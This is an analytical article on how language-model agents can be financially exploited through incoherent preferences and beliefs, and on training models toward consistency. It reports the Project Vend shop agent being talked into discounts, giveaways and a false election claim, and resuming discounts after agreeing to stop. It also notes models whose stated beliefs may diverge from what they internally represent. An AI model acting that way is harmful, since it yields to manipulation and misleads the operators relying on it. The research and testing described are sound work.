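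Song and colleagues never offered the models a trade, so their results don't show what a model would pay to switch. A model that passes both tests could still be exploited. Suppose it chooses A over B in 80 percent of sessions and B over A in the rest, and would pay $1 to swap for whichever it chooses in that session. A counterparty can repeat each offer in new sessions until the model accepts. Swapping B for A and back again takes 1/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 6.25 offers on average and earns the counterparty $2. A model that stopped switching once it had to pay wouldn't lose money this way, so a test needs to charge real fees.

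Other evidence on preferences is mixed. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews reviews, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Its inconsistencies wasted less than 0.3 percent of the budget on average, less than people waste in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that richer choices would be a harder test. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found circular preferences when models judged which of two written answers was better. Comparing contracts or suppliers is probably more like judging texts than comparing two numbers, so the tests with gambles may understate the problem.

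### Next-word prediction as a source of loss

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can be exploited because of how they work. A model calculates the probability of each possible next word, then outputs the most likely one or draws one at random. Goldstein objects that the most likely answer to a question about what to do may not be the one with the highest expected value.

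In Goldstein's example, two events, A and B, can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. The first view gives the most likely answer when the question is about A alone or B alone. When the question is about "A or B", the other two views give the same answer, and their combined weight is greater than the first view's.

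A casino now asks the model for the price at which it would be equally happy to buy or sell a $100 ticket on each event. The model buys A for $30, buys B for $40 and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts on the tickets cancel whatever happens, so the model is certain to lose $40. Averaging the three views would give prices of $21 for A, $25 for B and $46 for "A or B", so the first two would add up to the third.

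The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again.

Goldstein assumes that the model's word probabilities are consistent with what the words mean, so that its answers about "A or B" fit its answers about A and about B. Goldstein also assumes that the model stays uncertain about which number or ranking to report. In the example, every view has less than half the weight.

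The second assumption is doubtful. A model could be unsure about the event, average its estimates internally, and then put nearly all its next-word probability on "21 percent". Goldstein replies that training works against this, because the training text contains varied answers and extreme predictions are penalised. But Goldstein treats later training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, as irrelevant, and that training can teach a model to settle on one answer. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer when asked the same question again.

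The size of the loss also varies too much for next-word prediction alone to determine it. Goldstein's example allows a guaranteed profit of about 13 cents per dollar staked. The average profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated differed nearly a hundredfold between the most and least coherent models, though all of them generate text one token at a time. Goldstein has shown how a next-word predictor can be exploited, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that every such model must be exploitable enough to matter.

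The casino's question also does not allow separate buying and selling prices. Such prices would protect an agent that kept all three views as a set of priors.

### An agent that checks its trades

Goldstein accepts that the barrier disappears when a model answers all the questions in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. A developer can also wrap the model in a program that records every trade and can refuse the next one.

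The job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A lost $60 to a dean by paying for three swaps. A program could limit this loss by vetoing any deal that leaves the agent with something it ranks below what it has already given up. The agent starts with A and pays $20 to swap it for C. The dean then offers B for another $20. The agent prefers B to C, but the program vetoes the swap because the agent ranks B below A, which it gave up. The dean has collected only $20, for a contract the agent preferred to its first one.

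Some schemes work even on an agent that foresees them. In one from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent hears the whole plan in advance and, to keep option A, pays $20 at the start. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* also modifies the standard scheme so that foresight doesn't protect the agent. A record of past trades can't prevent a payment at the start, because no trades have happened yet.

To make the agent resolute, the program would have to compare complete plans before the first decision and then hold the model to the best one. In the candidate's case, it would decline the fee and block the later swaps even if the model chose them. The counterparty can't easily hide the plan from the program, because the scheme relies on the agent having that information.

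A checking program has other weaknesses. If many copies of a model trade at once, they need a shared record. The program must also detect when two descriptions refer to the same good, and it may need the model's help to do so. Most importantly, it compares trades only with the agent's own preferences and records, so it would not catch an agent that sells gold at half price every day, because those trades are consistent.

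Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to drain the resources of an AI system that had turned against them, and that keeping conversations short would preserve this option. A system with a good ledger would be hard to drain this way, but any customer could exploit a system without one for profit.

### A shop with persuasive customers

In June 2025 Anthropic described what happened when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

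The shop lost money, most steeply when it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Customers also talked Claudius into providing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

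One employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius also missed chances to make money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a staff refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, on a citrus fruit that went from $2.50 to $2.95.

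Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The company proposed stronger instructions, better search tools and software for keeping track of customers. For the longer term, it suggested training a model by rewarding good business decisions.

### Better tools and a lenient manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It had a web browser for checking prices, and it could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

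The shop expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. But the models, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff were getting tired of asking for discounts, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, to enforce financial discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of a sale, when a discount might have given up only part of it. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager approved about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model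 as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Review by a second agent running on the same model is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a program that blocks sales below cost.

Staff tested the shop in new ways. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this claim without evidence, then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic had to restore the AI manager. The company later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases, and they also found ways to get things for free.

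### A bet on the price of onions

One episode involved unknown probabilities. An engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, which it called the "middle estimate". The shop would pay the customer the difference if the January price was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower.

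The shop would owe $60 at $0.80 and receive $60 at $0.50. The deal would be fair if January prices were equally likely to be above or below $0.65, by similar amounts. But the range described what suppliers were charging at the time, and nothing suggests that either agent considered how far prices might move by January. A customer who had reason to expect a shortage could have made the offer because of it, and the shop would have charged nothing for taking the risk.

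An ambiguity-averse shopkeeper who thought the average January price could be anything from $0.50 to $0.80 would have fixed the price at $0.80 or more, or turned the deal down. Claudius and its manager instead treated the middle of the range as a reliable forecast. The plan ended only because another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, so nobody gained or lost anything.

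### What caused the losses

| Episode | Who gained | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Customers | Missing or wrong beliefs about cost |
| Repeated discounts and gifts | Customers | Persuasion |
| $100 offer for Irn-Bru ignored | Nobody | A failure to act on available information |
| False claim about the vote | The employees, briefly | Persuasion that created a wrong belief |
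| Onion contract | Nobody, since the manager cancelled it | An unknown price treated as known |

There is evidence that missing information contributed to the losses on the cubes. Claudius quoted prices for them without research, and loss-making weeks became rare once it could see its costs and had to check prices. Eagerness to please may also have contributed, because Claudius was quoting prices to customers who were excited about cubes. Missing information is a poor explanation for the discounts, because Claudius had heard the argument against them and agreed with it before it resumed offering them. It may also have lost track of its own decision, since Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in the first phase.

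Aversion to unknown odds would have pushed prices up, but Claudius lost money by charging too little. Suppose a shop must quote a price for a cube before it knows what the cube will cost, and its priors put the average cost anywhere from $60 to $100. A maxmin shop would ask for at least $100 and lose sales as a result. The Irn-Bru episode looks more like excessive caution, but Claudius had little to be unsure about, since the customer had offered a price and Claudius could have found the cost with a web search.

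Inconsistent preferences may explain part of the second phase. A manager that restricts discounts while handing out more refunds seems to respond to what a concession is called as well as what it costs, and a customer could exploit this by asking for the right kind. However, some of the refunds may have been for late or missing goods, which a sensible shop would also pay. Anthropic still attributes many of the problems to training in helpfulness, and says the models acted like a friend who wants to be nice. Tak and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Qwen3-4B would sell everyday items for less than it would pay for them.

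These attributions are tentative. The shop was a demonstration with no control group, and the published accounts describe selected, memorable episodes. Most of the customers worked for the company that made the model, and many were trying to make it fail.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled version of the shop could test each cause with a single order. Suppose an agent must decide whether to promise a customer an item it will buy later. The item will cost the agent $100 if a certain supplier is late and $60 if the supplier is on time. The agent knows only that the chance of a delay is between 30 and 70 percent, so the average cost is between $72 and $88.

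The customer first offers $84. An agent that assumes the chance is 50 percent expects a cost of $80 and accepts. A maxmin agent refuses, because the expected cost could be $88. To check whether the agent is just pessimistic about the supplier, the tester then swaps the two costs, so that the item is expensive if the supplier is on time. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single probability justifies refusing both orders. If the agent refuses both but accepts when told that the chance is exactly 50 percent, the unknown odds are probably the reason.

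Next, the customer offers only $70, and an agent that accepts loses money on average at every probability in the range. The following changes would then help identify why an agent accepts a bad deal.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| State the true chance of a delay | The agent stops accepting $70 | Wrong belief |
| Add a plea that contains no information about costs | The agent accepts $70 only after the plea | Persuasion |
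| State the chance, then let the customer charge $90 to cancel an order the agent took for $84 | The agent takes the order and later pays to cancel it, with no news in between | Inconsistent preferences |

Persuasion can also work by changing what an agent believes, as the false vote did. The tester should therefore ask the agent how likely a delay is, both before and after the plea. If the agent's estimate falls to 10 percent, the plea has misled it, since it now expects a cost of $64 and thinks $70 is a good price. If the estimate stays at 50 percent and the agent accepts anyway, it is knowingly giving money away, and better information won't stop it.

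This assumes that the agent acts on its stated estimate. Yamin (2026) tests that assumption by collecting both a model's probabilities and its decisions and checking whether they agree. Yamin points out that an agent can hold an inaccurate belief in good faith, but a model might also state a belief that fails such checks while internally it "knows better". If a shop agent reports a 50 percent chance of delay but prices every order as if delays never happened, none of the changes in the table would identify the problem.

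The test would be harder if news arrived partway through. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) studies settings where evidence arrives in sequence and a model has to revise its beliefs and then make decisions that fit them. In the shop, the supplier could send a message between the customer's order and the offer to cancel it. An agent might then lose money because it misread the message, because it read it correctly but didn't act on it, or because it was ambiguity-averse and the message made the odds less clear. To tell these apart, the tester would need to record the agent's estimate and price before and after the message, and repeat the test with a supplier whose chance of delay is known.

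## Training language models to obey axioms of rational choice

A developer who wants a less exploitable agent can check its trades from outside or train the model to be more consistent. Training for consistency is convenient because the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. The developer asks the model many related questions and penalises combinations of answers that no rational agent could give. In experiments on small language models, this kind of training removed most of the sure losses it targeted, but it also drove some models toward answers that were consistent but useless. One of the proposed penalties would also apply to a model merely for being ambiguity-averse.

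### Scoring choices without an answer key

A *representation theorem* states that choices satisfy a list of axioms if and only if some utility function, some beliefs, or both together, of a required kind, would produce them. If the choices satisfy the axioms, no other test of the same standard on the same data could find a fault.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train AI systems. Classical results such as Savage's cover an agent's preferences among all conceivable options, and nobody can collect all those preferences. Andrews therefore chooses three theorems that apply to a finite list of answers.

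| Theorem | What the model does | What its answers must fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | States probabilities for related events | One probability distribution | Arbitrage profit |
| Afriat | Divides budgets among goods at various prices | One utility function | Share of the budget wasted |
| Echenique and Saito | Divides budgets among tickets that pay in different states | One utility function and one probability distribution | How far payoffs must shrink before the contradictions disappear |

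A score of zero means the answers are consistent. In their stock experiment, Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program for arbitrage profit. The other two scores apply to what a model buys.

### Rice and beans

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on rice and beans in each of two weeks.

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 rice, 4 beans | $8 |
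| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 2 beans | $8 |

In week 1 the model could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer the week 1 basket. In week 2 it seems to prefer the week 2 basket. If more food is always better, no utility function fits both choices. If the model had swapped the two purchases, it would have got the same food for $16 instead of $20.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles like this one, including longer ones through many baskets. According to Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximize some utility function that favours having more.

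To turn this into a score, the tester multiplies each budget by the same factor before working out what the model could have afforded. At any factor below 0.8, the $8 alternatives are no longer affordable and the circle disappears, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model buys 3 rice and 3.5 beans in week 1 and the reverse in week 2, the other basket costs $9.50 and the penalty drops to 0.05. If it buys 4 rice and 3 beans, then the reverse, the penalty is zero. A penalty that changes gradually suits training because training improves a model in small steps.

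This score can miss a violation when the alternative basket costs exactly the budget. Andrews proves that random prices avoid this problem if the model spends its full budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. Other indices measure how much money an adversary could extract from the circle. They detect every violation, but their values can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

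### Beliefs and purchases together

A model can pass the test for GARP and still bet in a way that fits no single belief. Suppose it buys tickets that each pay $10 if a ball drawn from urn B is the colour on the ticket. In one session, red tickets cost $6 and black ones $4, and the model spends $80 on 10 red and 5 black. In another, red tickets cost $4 and black ones $6, and it spends $160 on 10 red and 20 black. These choices don't form a preference cycle, because the second purchase would have cost $140 in the first session, more than the model had.

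But an expected-utility agent that dislikes risk buys more of the more expensive ticket only if it thinks that ticket's colour is more likely. The choices in the $80 session require red to be at least 1.5 times as likely as black, and those in the $160 session require black to be at least 1.5 times as likely as red. Echenique and Saito's axiom rules out such contradictions. A tester can find this one by multiplying the two price ratios, 6/4 and 6/4. The product is 2.25, and any product above 1 violates the axiom.

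To compute the score, the tester shrinks the larger payoff in each comparison until it no longer exceeds the smaller one. Here 10 tickets must shrink to 5, and 20 to 10, so the factor and the penalty are both 0.5. Andrews found no published test of language models based on this theorem.

### From a score to a penalty

The procedure is the same for each theorem. A developer generates problems, collects the model's answers and computes the score. The developer can then report the score or add it to what training minimises:

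total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much consistency matters relative to the task. Andrews suggests putting the same problem to the model in several wordings, so that inconsistencies between paraphrases also raise the penalty. *Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and contains no experiments.

Common training methods assume some consistency in human ratings, but not in the model's own choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard training on these ratings fits a reward model whose assumptions are stricter than the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Newer methods relax those assumptions, and the survey found no study that tested whether the resulting language models satisfy GARP.

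### Learning from synthetic shoppers

A developer can also make the training data itself consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, prefer this to Andrews's penalty, which they say requires choosing λ and could affect training in unexpected ways. They also cite evidence that the budget-shrinking score is very sensitive to the test's design.

Aguiar and Kashaev worked with Chronos-2, an Amazon model with 120 million parameters that forecasts series of numbers. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each of whom bought three goods over 50 rounds at random prices. A program drew each purchase at random and kept it only if the shopper's history still satisfied GARP. They trained Chronos-2 further on 40,000 of these histories and kept the rest for validation.

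They then had the model forecast the choices of 154 people who had divided money among three assets in an experiment on ambiguity aversion, apparently the one that Dembo and colleagues analysed. They gave the model each person's first 35 rounds and the prices in the later ones. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP over all 50 rounds.

| Forecast | Average error, next round | Average error, next 10 rounds |
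|---|---|---|
| Random spending within the budget | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| Chronos-2 without the extra training | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| Chronos-2 trained on synthetic shoppers | 14.1 | 13.9 |

The extra training used perfectly consistent shoppers, but it helped to predict people who were mostly inconsistent. It reduced the error by 31 percent for the next round and by 17 to 18 percent over longer periods. Over ten rounds, the forecasts improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

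The comparison doesn't show that GARP was responsible. Aguiar and Kashaev did not train a second model on shoppers who divide their budgets at random without obeying GARP. These shoppers also spend their whole budget and tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, and a model could learn both patterns from them. Forecasting consistent choices is also different from making them, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a trained agent would be harder to exploit.

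### Training against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy trained language models directly against Dutch books. He argues that learning to predict text can itself make a model incoherent. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it, and the first author wrote 60 percent of the formal text and 40 percent of the casual text. The best possible predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in a casual one. A bettor can use casual language to buy a ticket from it for $0.40 that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use formal language to sell the ticket back for $0.60. Training on more text doesn't help, because learning to predict text never involves comparing the two answers.

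Dragonevskiy first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on true-or-false facts while penalising it for sure losses from two kinds of bets, those on a claim and its negation and those on the same claim in a Russian and an English question format. Over four runs, the typical guaranteed profit from negation bets against these models was 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the facts. But accuracy on new facts was also lower, at 79 percent instead of 86. In half the runs, the model became consistent by giving less accurate answers. Some models gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

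A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known, and used a weaker penalty for sure losses. Dragonevskiy ran each version ten times.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts plus both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two question formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
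| Profit from chains of comparisons, not penalised in training (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The accuracy penalty explains part of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats. A simpler alternative, moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, raised accuracy on negation pairs by 8.5 percentage points but lowered it on pairs of formats by about 3 points.

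The gains carried over to some questions outside training. The chains of comparisons test whether a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Training on facts alone made models worse at this, and the penalties prevented that decline. In the first experiment, bets on "and" statements were not clearly better than the untrained model's.

In another model, Phi-3.5-mini, the training halved the profit between formats. On a wording of negation that had not appeared in training, the profit was 0.005 for the trained model and 0.126 for the comparison model. On the familiar wording, the trained model's profit was almost exactly zero, far below 0.005, so some of what it learned was specific to that wording.

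Results were less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations disappeared, but one of four runs ended with only 51 percent factual accuracy. Changing the strength of either penalty avoided this in four further runs. All these experiments used short sentences built from templates, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on ordinary text.

### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers may also make its choices more consistent, without any training against the axioms. Tak and colleagues tested four axioms that together imply expected-utility maximisation when the probabilities are known:

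- *Completeness*: the model makes the same choice when the two options swap places, and never calls them incomparable.
- *Transitivity*: its choices among three options don't form a circle.
- *Continuity*: as the chance of getting $30 instead of $10 rises from 0 to 100 percent, the model switches only once between the gamble and a sure $20.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't reverse its preference.

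In several model families, models that reasoned at length satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Steering a model toward an emotion modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering lowered it more.

The continuity and independence tests prompted the model to maximise its money, so better compliance there may reflect better arithmetic more than steadier preferences. The written reasoning also doesn't always explain the choice. Given a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote a long argument that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", then chose the $30.

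All four tests use known probabilities or sure outcomes, so an agent can do well on them and still avoid unknown odds, as Qwen3-4B did.

### Why calibration is not enough

Developers usually judge a model's confidence by its *calibration*, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that this standard is too weak. A model that is right 60 percent of the time can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 60 percent confidence in every answer. It might then give 60 percent to each of two incompatible answers to the same question.

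*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of how a bettor can exploit a model even if all its answers are calibrated. Suppose event A happens half the time. The model always gives the correct probability for A, 0 or 100 percent, but always gives 50 percent for "not A". Both sets of answers are calibrated. When the model gives A no chance, a bettor can buy one ticket that pays $1 if A happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for $0.50 in total, and collect $1. When the model is certain of A, the bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.50 and pay out $1.

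To look for incoherence in practice, Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and used the share of samples that agreed as the model's confidence. On 31 percent of two-step questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when given the correct result of the first. This is incoherent because getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right.

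The violation rate was only 4.9 percent for the model's verbal confidence reports. Almost all of these reports were near certainty, so few of its answers could conflict. The sampling method also has a weakness, because how often a model repeats an answer may not match its confidence in that answer.

In Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning reduced the calibration error by 22 percent and violations of the rule for multiplying probabilities by 41 percent, but it hardly changed how much the model's confidence depended on wording. Matta and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human preferences. This training slightly improved calibration, increased violations of the multiplication rule by 15 percent, and left the model's confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest penalising logical violations in training,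 much as Andrews does.

### Coherent answers that are wrong

A model can reduce its penalty for incoherence to zero without learning anything about the world. Andrews acknowledges this and recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals. The collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment show that the problem arises in practice.

Adding known facts to the training solved most of the problem at the smaller scale and did not reduce accuracy on average. But developers have known facts only for some topics, and a penalty that doesn't require them is most attractive for the others. A model could therefore be accurate on the topics developers can check while its answers on other topics are consistent but not necessarily true.

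Larger models may look better on these tests than they are. Before any of Dragonevskiy's training, Qwen2.5-7B had almost no incoherence on the main measure, but it was also nearly certain about most claims, including ones about fictional things. Extreme answers are easily consistent with each other, so developers need to track a model's confidence as well as its coherence.

Incoherence can still reveal some errors. Kato uses a model's answers to related questions to calculate a lower bound on its calibration error that holds whatever the truth turns out to be. In tests of four predictors, the bound ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 across all seven combinations of predictor and dataset that reached the final stage. A bound of zero would mean only that the method found no error.

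### Menus that training left out

The guarantee behind Andrews's scores covers only the questions the model has answered. If a model passes 1,000 independent random tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3 percent of similar tests. But a counterparty who searches for the remaining failures needs only one to exploit the model.

Repairing one kind of inconsistency often leaves others, as Paleka and colleagues found when they corrected forecasts. Deciding whether a large collection of logically related probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A developer can efficiently rule out Dutch books built from, say, two or three claims, but ones that involve more claims may remain.

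Andrews proposes having a second model write new problems based on where the first has failed. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version, in which a small network divided its stakes among four sure-loss bets and four decoys without knowing which were which. By the end it was placing about 75 percent of its stakes on the sure-loss bets, up from about half. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against a bettor that always found the best bet. This shows that an adversary can learn to recognise a weakness in a list someone else has prepared, though a real counterparty would write its own offers.

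A counterparty can also change the role the model plays. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But Andrews cites evidence that assigning roles such as economist or biotechnology expert makes models' purchases less consistent. If a customer can write part of the prompt, training should include changes of role, at least when the same money is at stake in each role.

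### When ambiguity aversion counts as an error

Whether a penalty discourages ambiguity aversion depends on which axioms the developer chooses. Suppose a maxmin agent bets on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue, and puts the chance of green between two ninths and four ninths. Its utility is the logarithm of its winnings, so it is risk-averse. It divides $54 among tickets at one set of prices and $81 at another.

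| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price with $54 to spend | $1.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Tickets bought | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Price with $81 to spend | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Tickets bought | 27 | 30 | 30 |

With $54, the agent buys more red tickets than green ones even though red costs 1.2 times as much. An expected-utility agent with one prior would do this only if it thought red at least 1.2 times as likely as green. With $81, the agent buys more green than red, which requires green to be at least 0.9 times as likely as red. Since 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08, which is more than 1, no single prior fits both purchases. Echenique and Saito's test gives a penalty of 0.1.

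The agent's set of priors explains both purchases. With $54, it holds more green tickets than blue, so its worst case is an urn with few green balls. With $81, it holds equal numbers of green and blue tickets, so the unknown mix doesn't matter. Both purchases pass a test that allows several priors. They also satisfy GARP, so they contain no cycle that a counterparty could exploit to impose a sure loss on the agent. Training against the single-prior penalty would still push the agent to treat the unknown mix as a known probability.

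Andrews notes that some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to be ambiguity-averse, and points to tests for finite data that permit ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues applied tests of this kind to people. These tests accept a wider range of behaviour, so they catch fewer mistakes.

An agent that is allowed several priors can still be exploited by Elga and Gustafsson's money pump. It could pass these tests perfectly and still pay $18 to avoid news, because none of them presents news between offers. A developer who wants to keep ambiguity aversion would need to add sequences with news between offers to training and give the agent a way to follow its original plan, such as the infra-Bayesian update. Training for a single prior removes this weakness if the training succeeds, but the agent then depends on that prior being reasonable.

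The completeness axiom raises a similar issue. Tak's test counts "incomparable" as a failure, although an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump against them by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

A model that states ranges of probabilities could escape a penalty for sure losses by making every range very wide. Dragonevskiy proposes rewarding narrow ranges while letting other bettors profit whenever a range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Dragonevskiy conjectures that these pressures would balance at a width that matches the model's real uncertainty, but experiments so far have trained models only on single probabilities.
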